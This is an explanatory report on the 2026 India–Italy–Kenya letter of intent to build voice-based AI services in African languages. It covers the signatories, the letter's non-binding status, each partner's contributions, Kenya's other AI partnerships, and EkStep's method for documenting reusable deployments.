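# The India, Italy and Kenya partnership on artificial intelligence for Africa

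## What was signed in New Delhi, and by whom

The India, Italy and Kenya partnership on artificial intelligence aims to build AI services for people in Africa, chiefly ones they can use by speaking their own language. It began in February 2026, when an Italian ministry, a Kenyan ministry and an Indian foundation signed a non-binding Letter of Strategic Intent in New Delhi.

The partners signed the letter alongside the AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits held in the Global South. Government representatives from 118 countries attended the summit's opening, according to the Times of Oman's *India, Italy, Kenya announce AI trilateral partnership* (2026). The signing took place at the Italian Pavilion, where eight Italian companies and start-ups had stands, according to the Embassy of Italy in New Delhi's *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa*.

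Kenya's Ministry of ICT gives the fullest official account in *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026), which lists five sectors: agriculture, health, education, livelihoods and public services. The partners want voice services that work in local languages and in places with weak internet connections. The ministry also lists "data ownership" as a priority but doesn't explain who would own what. The partners plan to share resources such as multilingual voice models and affordable computing power so that each new service costs less to start.

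The Kenyan account omits two further commitments, which are probably the easiest to check later. In *Italy, India, and Kenya strengthen collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi announced a working group from the three countries to guide and monitor the first 15 use cases. The news site iAfrica reported that the partners would launch those 15 "as early as 2026", which could mean launching all of them that year or only the first, in December. Decode39's *Italy, India and Kenya launch AI alliance* also reports that the first use cases would start from 2026, but gives no number.

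The three partners also share with a wider coalition the goal of reaching 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030. A diffusion pathway is a documented deployment, with a playbook and reusable tools, that another organisation can copy. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) lists twelve founders of the coalition: the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the Gates Foundation, Google's foundation, the AI company Anthropic, and five other organisations, including EkStep. The Indian government is not on the list. Members don't have to contribute money; EkStep asks them mainly for knowledge and time. Because the goal is shared, the coalition could reach 100 even if none of the 15 use cases worked, and the three partners would be only partly to blame if it fell short.

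### The terms

A use case is one specific service for one group of users, such as spoken crop advice for maize farmers. The announcements give no rule for counting use cases, so software that advises both maize farmers and coffee growers might count as one or two.

A voice service usually runs three pieces of software in sequence. Speech recognition turns the caller's speech into text. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, composes an answer. Speech synthesis turns that answer into sound. A farmer who asks in Swahili for today's maize price hears the reply in Swahili and never has to read anything. The weakness of this design is that errors in one step affect the next. If speech recognition gets the name of the crop wrong, the language model gives an answer about the wrong crop.

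iAfrica mentions only "speech-to-text", which is the first link. The partners themselves have the whole chain in mind. In May 2026 they demonstrated one in Swahili at the GITEX Kenya technology fair, as the AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *India, Italy and Africa unite to bring voice AI* (2026) describes.

Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems on which governments and companies build their services. India's best-known examples are its digital identity system and its payments network. French President Emmanuel Macron said the payments network can process 20 billion transactions a month, according to iAfrica's report from the summit. A company that sells insurance by phone can use both systems to identify customers and collect money instead of building its own. EkStep's chief executive, Shankar Maruwada, wants something similar for AI. At a summit session on 20 February,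 he spoke of "shared rails that compress learning curves, cost and risk", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026).

"Sovereign AI" is the slipperiest of these terms. Roughly, it means AI whose data, models and machines a country or community controls, but people disagree about how much control the phrase demands. A helpful breakdown came from outside the partnership. Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for public-service management, described three levels at the same session:

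- data sovereignty, which means knowing where the data is;
- operational sovereignty, which means having access to the data and control over it;
- technological sovereignty, which means understanding and controlling the technology itself.

A country can have the first level without the third. Its farmers' voice recordings may sit in a data centre in its own capital while it still depends on a foreign company's model to interpret them. The Embassy of Italy in New Delhi writes of "data-sovereign" AI, which sounds like one of the first two levels. Kenya's ministry writes only of "sovereign" pathways. Neither explains which machines or models an African government would control.

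### The organisations behind the letter

Italy takes part through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which its Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy leads jointly with UNDP. G7 leaders endorsed the hub at their 2024 summit in Borgo Egnazia, when Italy held the presidency. It opened in Rome on 20 June 2025, as UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) reports. Eva Spina of the ministry chairs the hub's highest body, the executive steering group.

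The Hub is mainly a broker. One of its programmes helps African start-ups get computing time, another introduces builders of AI infrastructure to governments and investors, and a third offers security assessments and training. It groups this work under five headings: data, green compute, talent, trust and financing. The Hub had 14 African partner countries at its launch. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi now counts 18, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gabon, Rwanda and Zambia added. The G7's endorsement gives the Hub standing but does not make the group's other six members parties to the letter.

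UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, handles the Hub's implementation. Kenya's ministry mentions UNDP when describing who leads the partnership but does not list it as a signatory. In practice UNDP and the Hub are hard to separate, since Keyzom Ngodup Massally, UNDP's AI director, also directs the Hub.

Both the Hub and the letter belong to the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's programme for economic cooperation with African countries. The plan is named after Enrico Mattei, who built up the Italian energy company Eni in the 1950s. Adolfo Urso, Italy's industry minister, describes the Hub as a way to pursue development through private companies and "market-driven projects". For Italy, the letter adds to a programme that already had offices, partner countries and political backing.

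EkStep Foundation is an Indian non-profit that develops open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Nandan Nilekani co-founded it after leading the creation of India's digital identity system. EkStep's main technical contribution to the partnership is VoicERA, an open-source system that combines a telephone or app, speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis into one voice service.

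### Who signed

Reports in February could easily give the impression that three ministers signed the letter. iAfrica reported that the ministers "formalized" it. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi wrote that they "represented" the three countries. Decode39 presented the three ministries as the parties and described EkStep as only an implementing partner.

Kenya's Ministry of ICT gives names, and they are different ones.

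| Side | Signatory | Position | Minister present as witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Eva Spina | Chair of the AI Hub's executive steering group, Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy | Adolfo Urso |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema | Secretary for ICT, Digital Economy and Emerging Technologies | William Kabogo Gitau |
| India | Shankar Maruwada | Chief executive, EkStep Foundation | Ashwini Vaishnaw |

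The Kenyan list is the most reliable because it comes from one of the signatories, gives each person's office, and separates those who signed from those who watched. The Embassy of Italy in New Delhi names the same three institutions as signatories. The embassy also reprints an Economic Times article, but that article repeats the partners' press release almost word for word, so it adds little confirmation. The other versions are probably imprecise, since a minister who stands behind the table while an official signs has, in a sense, represented the country.

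The Times of Oman, in a report from the Indian news agency ANI, lists Nilekani, Urso and Kabogo as present at the signing but does not mention India's minister, Vaishnaw. This may be a simple omission, but it matters a little because Vaishnaw's attendance is the only direct link between the signing and the Indian government.

Two of the three signatures came from government officials and the third from the head of a private non-profit, so "India" is less precise in the headlines than "Italy" or "Kenya". Maruwada can commit EkStep's staff, software and funds, but not a ministry's budget or India's public computing capacity. A minister who witnesses a letter shows approval but doesn't promise support. If the Indian contribution stopped, Kenya's ministry would have to raise this with a foundation.

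The Indian government does sign such documents itself. At the same summit, its IndiaAI Mission signed a Statement of Intent with Business Sweden, a trade-promotion body, as Digital India's *Archive Press Releases* records. So having EkStep sign looks like a choice, although no official has explained it in public statements about the letter. It may not weaken the Indian side much. VoicERA is open source and EkStep already has the people who understand it, so a ministry's signature would not have made the software easier to obtain. The lack of a government signature would matter if the partnership needed something that only the Indian state can supply.

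That state came closest to making a commitment three months later. In the *Italy-India Joint Declaration* (Governments of Italy and India, 2026), dated 20 May, the two prime ministers agreed to work on "trilateral initiatives with African partners" in areas including artificial intelligence and digital public infrastructure. They also agreed to collaborate on AI in third countries. The declaration is a statement of general policy that the partnership fits. It discusses the February summit but does not mention Kenya, EkStep or the letter.

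The partners appear to have signed on Wednesday 18 February, but that date comes from one news report, and the official announcements do not specify the day. iAfrica reported that they signed on a Wednesday and placed the Nairobi AI Forum of 9–10 February in the previous week. Kenya's ministry dated its announcement the 19th, the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the summit, so it may have announced the signing a day later.

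### What a non-binding letter obliges anyone to do

Parties sign letters of intent when they agree on a direction but have not yet settled the terms. The Embassy of Italy in New Delhi describes this one as "technical", which probably means that officials concluded it at working level, and "non-binding", which means that the partners have no legal duty to deliver what they described. Kenya could not claim damages for the lost software if EkStep dropped the project, and the other two could not use the letter to restore the computing time Italy offers African start-ups if Italy cut it.

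The letter could not have been a treaty between the three countries, whatever its wording, because only states and international organisations can make treaties and EkStep is neither.

The press and some officials have described the letter in grander terms, which do not change its legal weight. IANS called it a "pact" in *AI pact between Italy, India and Kenya to boost inclusive innovation*, Decode39 called it an "alliance", and Antonio Bartoli, Italy's ambassador to India, spoke of a "trilateral agreement" in an interview in Kenya Star's *India, Italy can expand cooperation in Africa through AI Hub* (2026).

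A letter like this can still be useful. Officials in each place know whom to call and have a reason to spend working hours on the project. It also puts some reputation at stake, since ministers attended and their governments publicised the result. Most importantly, it can lead to binding documents, such as a grant agreement, a contract with a telephone company, or rules about who may use farmers' voice recordings. Letters of intent sometimes contain a few binding clauses themselves, often about confidentiality, but it is impossible to tell whether this one does without seeing the text.

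### What the partners have made public

The partners do not appear to have published the letter's text. Kenya's ministry and the two Italian embassies describe the letter without attaching it, and none of the three gives a budget. The only public dates are 2026 for the first use cases and 2030 for the coalition's 100 pathways. A fuller written plan may exist, since a speaker in UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) refers to a "roadmap" that the partners were taking to the New Delhi summit.

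There is also no public list of the 15 use cases. The AI Hub's May 2026 release describes uses in farming and finance and names several companies that were preparing or discussing pilots, but it does not identify any of these as one of the 15. At that point the partners were still writing the documentation that would let others copy their work.

The letter has no published budget. iAfrica mentions a venture capital fund for African start-ups, initially of €50 million, but its promoters are two private firms, Primo Capital and Harmonic Innovation Group, and the fund is part of the AI Hub's wider work. In September 2026, Capital FM's *Italy Commits Sh10 Billion to Ai Infrastructure in Africa* (2026) reported an Italian commitment of 10 billion shillings for AI infrastructure in 14 African countries, with Kenya in a leading role. That report does not mention India, EkStep or the letter. Some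 of this money might eventually reach the partnership's services, but neither sum is a budget for them.

Without the text, the partnership's scope is also unclear. In February, the two Italian embassies described its purpose as collaboration on AI infrastructure, with particular attention to voice. Kenya's ministry put voice services at the centre. By June, the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Hub for Sustainable Development* (2026) was describing a partnership on "Voice AI Pathways", which is closer to the Kenyan version. An infrastructure partnership would have to provide computers and the electricity to run them, whereas a voice partnership could succeed with rented machines if farmers and patients got useful answers in their own languages.

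## What each partner supplies and wants in return

India brings software, Italy brings a supercomputer and industrial contacts, and Kenya brings local companies and a route into other African markets. In February, Kenya's Ministry of ICT credited India with "innovation expertise, digital public goods and know-how" (digital public goods are software and data that anyone may reuse), Italy with the AI Hub and its industrial partners, and Kenya with an "on-the-ground ecosystem and leadership in Africa". In May, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development named most of the specific contributions. EkStep supplies VoicERA, and the Italian computing centre Cineca supplies time on Leonardo, its supercomputer in Bologna. The Hub listed the third partner as "Africa" instead of Kenya, and named two companies under that heading, one Kenyan and one Ugandan.

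The Kenyan company, MsingiAI, built the Sauti models for Swahili speech recognition and synthesis. The Ugandan company, Crane AI Labs, built speech models for Luganda, one of Uganda's main languages. It also built the Swahili language model that composed the answers in the May demonstration. A single spoken exchange on stage in Nairobi depended on Kenyan speech software, a Ugandan language model and the Indian system that joined them.

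Some of the know-how also went from Africa to India. Crane had compressed its voice software enough to run on a mobile phone without an internet connection, and the Hub reports that EkStep's engineers "had not previously come across voice AI at that level of compression". This comes from a press release, but it would be an odd claim to invent, since it makes a small Ugandan firm look better than the partner that is supposed to supply the software.

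The Kenyan government's contribution is less clear. It organised the Nairobi AI Forum with Italy. UNDP announced that 130 innovators from across Africa received computing time at the forum. The government can also introduce foreign partners to companies with customers in several countries, such as Equity Bank, with which the partners were discussing services in Kenya and Rwanda.

### What Italy and India want

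Italy wants a relationship with Africa based more on business than aid. Decode39 reports that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni has tried to recast Italy as Europe's gateway to the continent, involving both private industry and the state. Italian firms have begun to benefit. *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that African AI companies signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European firms in Bologna in June 2026 under the AI Hub.

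Italy had settled on Kenya well before the letter. Before the Hub opened in June 2025, Fausta Bergamotto, an Italian undersecretary for business, visited Nairobi and said Kenya had "everything it takes to become a regional compute hub". Decode39's *Italy bets on Kenya for AI leadership in Africa* reports that Bergamotto pointed to the country's data centres, undersea cables and technology companies. Kenya was already a priority country in the Mattei Plan, and it accepted an invitation to join the Hub's governance. It probably became the African signatory because it was already part of the Italian programme. There is no sign that African governments competed for the role.

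Antonio Bartoli, Italy's ambassador in New Delhi, called India "a flag bearer of the Global South" in an interview with the news agency ANI (2026). He did not explain how this benefits Italy, but an Indian partner probably makes an Italian programme in Africa look less European. EkStep also has finished software to offer.

Italy also wants closer ties with India for their own sake, and the African work is a small part of that effort. In their May declaration, the Governments of Italy and India set a goal of €20 billion in annual trade by 2029 and covered defence, ports, critical minerals and the recruitment of nurses. Only one of its 39 numbered paragraphs mentions Africa. Two days later, Modi and Meloni (2026), in *Italy and India*, wrote of a "special strategic partnership" between the two countries.

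Italian officials told Decode39 that the letter was a practical extension of the two countries' action plan for 2025–2029. The *Italy-India Joint Strategic Action Plan 2025-2029* (Governments of Italy and India, 2024) gives this little support. It mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list with telecoms and digital services, as a field for partnerships "in both countries", and does not mention Africa. The two prime ministers agreed on joint work with African partners only in May 2026, three months after the signing in New Delhi. The officials may have meant that the letter follows the spirit of the plan, which is reasonable, but the plan is broad enough that the same could be said of many other agreements.

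India's interest is harder to document because a foundation signed for the Indian side. The nearest thing to an official statement is the May declaration, in which the Indian government links joint projects on digital public infrastructure to its own "development partnership in Africa". Decode39 reports that New Delhi is trying to export its way of building digital identity and payment systems across the Global South, and that Indian policymakers see a chance to shape standards for sovereign AI.

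If a Kenyan ministry builds its farm advice line on VoicERA, which is free Indian software, its engineers will learn how the system works, and the next ministry will find it easier to use the same system than to start with another. India earns no licence fee, but Indian companies that know the system would have an advantage in winning maintenance work.

Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, sees the letter as part of a wider diplomatic effort. *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026) attributes three aims to the Indian government: to be the country that convenes the Global South on AI, to attract investment, and to shape international norms without accepting binding rules. Talking about wider access to AI also helps India resist rules written mainly by rich countries. On this reading, India benefited from hosting the signing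 in February, whether or not farmers use the service.

### Kenya's plan to be the hub

Kenya wants to become Africa's leading hub for "model innovation", meaning a place that develops AI models as well as using them, according to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). The strategy has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, puts regional leadership first among its observations.

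The Kenyan government says the country lacks computing power and advanced AI specialists, and relies heavily on foreign data centres. It also warns that dependence on international organisations and private companies for funding "may limit the sustainability and autonomy" of local work. Germany, the EU, Canada and Britain supported the writing of the strategy itself.

The letter fits these needs fairly well. Leonardo helps with the shortage of computing power, and a Swahili voice service would be the sort of local product the government wants. But the strategy requires 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. Italy has committed 10 billion shillings to AI infrastructure in 14 countries, which would cover about a fifteenth of the strategy's cost even if Kenya received all of it.

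Kenya's foreign ministry expects the Italian money to help African countries build their own capabilities rather than remain dependent on outside technology, Capital FM reported. That goal is in some tension with relying on outside money. Who owns and runs the machines after Italy stops paying will determine whether the money reduces dependence.

### Who speaks for the rest of Africa?

Kenya signed a plan for the whole continent, but its signature does not commit any other African government. A working group from the three signatory countries guides the choice of the first 15 use cases, so a Ugandan or Senegalese ministry has no seat when the partners choose which languages and services come first.

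Other Africans can also influence the work. Ethiopia's government helped found the coalition behind the 100 pathways, and the AI Hub counts 18 African partner countries. African firms have a different kind of influence, because the work depends on what they can build. For example, the May demonstration included Luganda because a Ugandan company had made models for it. Starting with existing models is sensible, but it favours languages that already have a capable start-up. Speakers of other languages would need someone in the working group to argue for them.

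Other governments also want the role Kenya has claimed. The Kenyan government records in its own strategy that Rwanda's national policy aims to make Rwanda "Africa's Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence". *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) describes heads of state as competing too. A ministry in Kigali might still adopt a good service from Nairobi, but it would have less reason to if the service were tied to Kenya's claim to lead the continent.

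The African Union does not appear to have taken a public position on the letter. Neither Kenya's ministry in February nor the AI Hub in May mentioned one. The union's Continental AI Strategy, as summarised in Kenya's own strategy, encourages member states to create national AI councils, set technical standards, and test AI systems before approving them for use. These measures do not conflict with the partnership's goals, although a health service approved in Kenya could need fresh approval in each country it entered.

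More recently, Saidou Madougou of the African Union Commission told a joint event with the EU that AI could support the African Union's priorities in health, food security and industry. The Brussels Times' *AU–EU partnership targets AI for tackling health, food security, and sustainability* (2026) reports a call at the same event for shared leadership to protect data sovereignty. The event was about scientific research, so it is only indirect evidence of how the African Union would view a voice service designed by three countries.

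At the Italy–Africa summit in Rome in January 2024, Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, told Meloni that African countries would have liked to be consulted before Italy announced the Mattei Plan. Critics have also pointed out that most of the plan's initial €5.5 billion came from existing Italian climate and development funds. The letter partly answers the complaint about consultation because an African government co-signed it, though only one did.

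In a table of groups with a stake in its national AI strategy, Kenya's government marked the African Union and the East African Community "keep informed" and foreign development agencies and investors "must be involved". Giving regional bodies lower priority is understandable in a national strategy, but it would be a poor model for a programme meant to serve the continent.

### Kenya's other partners

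The letter is one of several AI partnerships that Kenya is pursuing, and some of them cover the same ground.

France is working with Kenya on a programme to help young African researchers turn their work into businesses. The programme spans six countries and sets aside €1.9 million for African language models, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenya and France Push Africa Forward AI Clusters Across Six Countries*. In September, Kenya signed a five-year data and AI agreement with the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, beginning with El Niño monitoring, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*. The same month, Kenya was preparing a declaration on AI safety with countries including Britain and Australia, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

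Kenya also signed a joint declaration in September with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. It covers skills, research, safety and public-sector uses, according to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*. Only days earlier, Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on misuse of its technology, according to Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026). The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) says that report described cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns, with case studies from Kenya and several other African countries. Anthropic is also a founder of the 100-pathways coalition, so Kenya now deals with the company through two channels.

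The largest overlap is with the EU. The European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue* describes a roadmap for digital cooperation that the two sides launched at a meeting in Brussels on 23–24 November. They agreed to link Kenya with the EU's AI Factories, centres that give companies and researchers computing power and technical help, and to concentrate on uses such as agriculture and "language diversity". They will also explore a shared computing facility for Kenyan start-ups and researchers. Leonardo, in Bologna, is part of an AI Factory, so a Kenyan start-up might one day be able to use it through either arrangement.

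The EU roadmap resembles the New Delhi letter in another way. Williams (2026), in *EU and Kenya launch digital roadmap and move towards data adequacy*, notes that the joint statement gives no timetable for the infrastructure works and does not identify who will fund them. The EU has, however, separately put €102 million (about 15 billion shillings) into Kenya's digital plans, according to *Kenya Secures €102 Million EU Funding* (2026). Italy has committed less than that for 14 countries.

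A US technology agreement with Kenya remains only an idea. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (2026), Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, proposes that the United States offer Kenya the kind of agreement it has signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Her proposal rests on the view that Kenya is a "swing state", a country that could end up relying mainly on either American or Chinese AI.

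Having many partners may strengthen Kenya's bargaining position, because one offer can encourage a better one. Munga's article is a small piece of evidence for this. It lists the India–Italy–Kenya partnership among the rival offers that should worry Washington, along with a British fund, a $1 billion initiative from the United Arab Emirates and China's much larger programmes. Having several partners also protects Kenya if one leaves. In March 2025 the Kenyan government listed the US Agency for International Development among the funders it needed to involve, and Washington wound the agency down later that year.

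Still, the analyst has only urged Washington to make an offer. None of the announcements shows Kenya using one partner's terms to get better terms from another. The letter gives Kenya little to bargain with anyway, because Kenya can't enforce the promises in it.

The argument that working with many partners scatters effort draws on Kenya's own account of its weaknesses. The government reports a "huge shortage" of advanced specialists and says that several regulators work without a unified approach. Officials and innovators it consulted worried that politics would decide which AI projects got attention. *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), from the University of Cape Town, also finds that Kenya lacks responsive regulation, although it leads sub-Saharan Africa in developing AI. Each new agreement needs meetings, reports and technical staff, and the same few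 people probably do much of this work. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, held the 2025 talks with Bergamotto, co-wrote an article promoting the work with Italy and speaks for the government on the AI safety declaration.

Splitting support across separate programmes matters less for computing time than for speech data. Kenya would benefit from computing time from both Italy and the EU, and little of it would be wasted. But if the French, European and trilateral programmes each pay people to record Swahili while nobody records smaller languages, they will duplicate each other's work. Open licences would reduce this problem. Crane has released its voice software under one of the most permissive open licences, so a French-funded team could build on it now.

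### A third way between Washington and Beijing

The most ambitious claim for the partnership comes from Decode39, which presents it as a "third pathway" for countries that do not want to depend on the United States or China, and as proof that middle powers can shape digital rules if they act together. Diplomats involved in the talks favour "right-sized AI", meaning modest, modular computing sites matched to local electricity supply and demand, over the giant data centres that American companies build.

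A government that can take open Indian software, adapt it with a Ugandan company and train models in Bologna can more easily refuse a bad contract. But the three partners are still part of the American system. At the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, and signed a separate statement with Washington on AI. Nachiappan expects "sovereign AI" to mean interdependence more than autonomy for India, because the country will still need foreign chips, cloud services and models. Crane trained its Luganda models on Nvidia A100 chips, and its Swahili language model builds on Google's Gemma family of models.

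Kenya does not seem to want to break with American or Chinese technology companies. Its government counts investments by Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Huawei among the country's strengths. For Kenya, the partnership looks more like an extra supplier than an alternative bloc to the United States and China.

It is also a small supplier. China pledged $50 billion to Africa in 2024, including 20 digital infrastructure projects, as Munga notes. The Emirati initiative covers education, agriculture and infrastructure, according to Njaaga in *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*. The New Delhi letter has no published budget, and the comparison is rough because the Chinese and Emirati sums pay for much more than voice services.

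Early press coverage was favourable. Techarena (2026), a Kenyan technology site, called the partnership "one of the most structured international AI collaborations involving an African government", and IANS relayed a Nigerian outlet's praise for Kenya as a gateway and Italy as a bridge. Both assessments date from February, when there was only an announcement to judge, and the Nigerian one closely follows the partners' own description. Decode39, though otherwise sympathetic, gave a more specific warning that delivery would depend on "financing and execution". Nachiappan made a similar point about AI summits in general, where large pledges are often kept unevenly.

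The partners have shown more progress on execution than on finance. In an article on 16 February, Thigo, UNDP's Keyzom Ngodup Massally and the Italian ambassador to Kenya argued that the Nairobi forum marked a move from dialogue to delivery. By May the partners had a working demonstration, which is real progress, although a demonstration on a stage is limited evidence of how a service would perform in daily use.

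The AI Hub argued in May that no single fund could meet Africa's varied needs. It wants a continent-wide system for turning AI projects into proposals that investors and public buyers can accept, and warns that without one "even the strongest models and best compute risk staying as pilots". The proposal does not identify who will pay for the 15 use cases.

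## Choosing a service and recording how it was built

The partners' method comes mostly from EkStep. A team picks one service for one group of people and prepares the institutions around it. The team then documents its work as a diffusion pathway, so the next organisation doesn't have to work everything out again.

### Why pilots stall

*AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale* (Kapoor and Lall, 2026) opens with the example of a government department that runs a successful trial of an AI assistant for sorting applications and drafting replies. A month later, staff are still running the old process alongside it, their supervisors worry about who will answer for mistakes, and nobody trusts the new screen. Kapoor and Lall call this "pilot purgatory". Shalini Kapoor is EkStep's chief strategist for data and AI, and Tanvi Lall works at People+ai, an EkStep initiative.

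Kapoor, Trisha Ray and Keyzom Ngodup Massally, the AI Hub's director, wrote in a 2026 article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that organisations abandon up to 30% of generative AI projects after a first trial. An organisation that drops three weak ideas in ten may be choosing well, so the figure isn't very alarming. Projects that run for years without reaching many people probably waste more.

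Sunil Wadhwani described one such case at the New Delhi summit. He and his brother launched an AI institute in India in 2018, hired a strong technical team and spent a couple of years building tools, "and nothing happened". According to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships* (2026), the tools began to spread once the institute worked with government from the first day and made sure they saved health workers and teachers effort. One Indian state has since made the institute's reading tool mandatory for 3 million schoolchildren. Wadhwani was judging his own institute, and a mandatory tool can reach many children without helping them much, but his openness about the early failure makes his account more credible.

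Government purchasing is another obstacle. Brazil's Esther Dweck told the summit that civil servants are used to buying the cheapest, least risky option because auditors may penalise them for mistakes. At the same session, Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation described thousands of small pilots in which each ministry builds its own version of the same thing. Digital Watch reported that the foundation is funding "scaling hubs" in Rwanda, Nigeria and Senegal to bring such projects together, and plans one in Kenya.

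### What a pathway contains

EkStep Foundation requires every pathway to have two parts. The playbook is a step-by-step account of the deployment that covers who had to take part, which design choices mattered, and how the builders kept the trust of the institutions involved. The toolkit contains things another team can use directly, such as software, tests, training materials and templates for data agreements. It must also have safety material, including a list of known failures and the conditions under which a team should pause the service.

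A pathway is supposed to guide the next adopter, so it needs more than a case study's account of what someone else did. A case study of a farm service might mention that the state recruited thirty partner organisations. A playbook should explain which of those partners a Kenyan county needs and whom to approach first, and the toolkit should contain an agreement that the county can adapt.

EkStep counts a pathway towards the 100 once it is "sufficiently complete for another organisation to use as a genuine starting point". It also wants the 100 to be distinct, validated and spread across sectors and places, so that a handful of well-funded projects can't make up the total. It promises to report progress publicly, with a shared repository as the main record.

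EkStep does not say who will decide whether a pathway is complete. The rule also does not require another organisation to have used the pathway, or the original service to have helped anyone, so a well-documented farm service could count even if it made no difference to harvests.

It is also slightly unclear who founded the coalition behind the target. An earlier version of EkStep Foundation's announcement lists eleven founders. The later version adds IIIT-B, a technology university in Bengaluru, as a twelfth, but still refers to eleven elsewhere. The founders also include Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, and two think tanks, the Observer Research Foundation and Carnegie India. Carnegie India published Kapoor and Lall's article, so the method and much of the case for it come from inside the coalition.

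### The Use Case Adoption Framework

Kapoor and Lall's article sets out the Use Case Adoption Framework, a way of deciding what a service is for and what it needs before it can grow. They define a use case as a promise to "improve a specific outcome for a specific person in a specific context". "Deploy a chatbot" fails this definition because it doesn't mention anyone whose life should get better. A team has to settle three things:

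- the persona, meaning who will use the service and what would make them trust it;
- the purpose, meaning the problem that person has;
- the pathway, meaning how the service will get from a pilot to a whole population, and which institution will stand behind its answers.

"Pathway" has a narrower meaning in the framework than in the coalition's target. The framework's pathway is a plan made at the start, while the coalition counts records of services that organisations have already deployed.

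The team then addresses the needs that recur in farming, health and education, which Kapoor and Lall call horizontal enablers. It must get permission to use the right data and arrange for someone to keep them current. It must decide which languages and dialects to support, and check that speech recognition works with local accents and background noise. Staff need training and, often, different duties. The team also sets limits on what the system may tell people, and decides when a human takes over and who is accountable for harm.

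These are called horizontal because one project's work can serve another. Ray, Massally and Kapoor give the example of Crane AI Labs, the Ugandan company whose models featured in the May demonstration. Crane built a test of how well AI models understand Ugandan culture, and the test then became part of the British government's library of AI evaluations.

EkStep's account of its farm service in the Indian state of Maharashtra suggests who must take part, though Kapoor and Lall give no fixed list. Government bodies, data providers, research institutions and extension workers (officials who advise farmers in person) all had to agree before farmers could use the service. Janet Zhou, who works on AI for global development, argued at another summit session that government should be involved from the design stage, according to Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network* (2026). Given what Dweck said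 about purchasing, the group should probably include someone authorized to sign a contract.

The framework is more helpful for defining a service than for choosing between two. Kapoor and Lall don't offer a scoring system or a minimum standard for any of the enablers. The working group picking the first 15 use cases could describe maize advice in Kenya and maternal health advice in Senegal equally well and still have no way to rank them. The framework also lacks a step for asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and for some farmers a weekly radio programme might be enough. Saurabh Garg, the top official in India's statistics ministry, said in the same session as Zhou that AI is "perhaps something like a solution in search of a problem".

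### Where the 30/70 claim comes from

To support the method, EkStep often cites a finding that technology made up roughly 30% of what AI use cases needed to reach scale, while data, language support, training, accountability and agreement within organisations made up the other 70%. It says the team that wrote the framework found this by examining hundreds of use cases, and that the split apparently held "across sectors and continents".

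Kapoor and Lall's article doesn't contain this figure. The notes to a Carnegie India podcast by Singh, Kapoor and Lall (2026), also called *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, mention research on more than 1,000 use cases in 25 countries, but they give neither the split nor a method for calculating it. It is also unclear what the percentages measure. They could be shares of money, staff hours or obstacles, or the share of projects that failed for each reason, and these would give very different answers.

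The split also depends on what counts as technology. EkStep puts language support in the non-technological 70%, but getting a computer to understand spoken Luganda is a technical job. One guess is that the split comes from counting headings, because EkStep mentions a framework with six dimensions and names four of them, or 67%, as non-technological. Without a published method, the 30/70 split is best treated as a rule of thumb.

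The general idea has better support than the number. In *Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 cases of companies using AI and found that similar technology led to very different results. In their view, the difference always came from the organisation and "was never the AI model". But companies can usually buy models that already work in the languages their staff speak. For a service in one of Kenya's smaller languages, there may be no usable speech model to buy, and then the technology could easily be more than 30% of the work.

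### Maharashtra, Ethiopia and Amul

EkStep's main evidence that pathways save time comes from three farm services built in sequence. The first took nine months, the second three months and the third three weeks.

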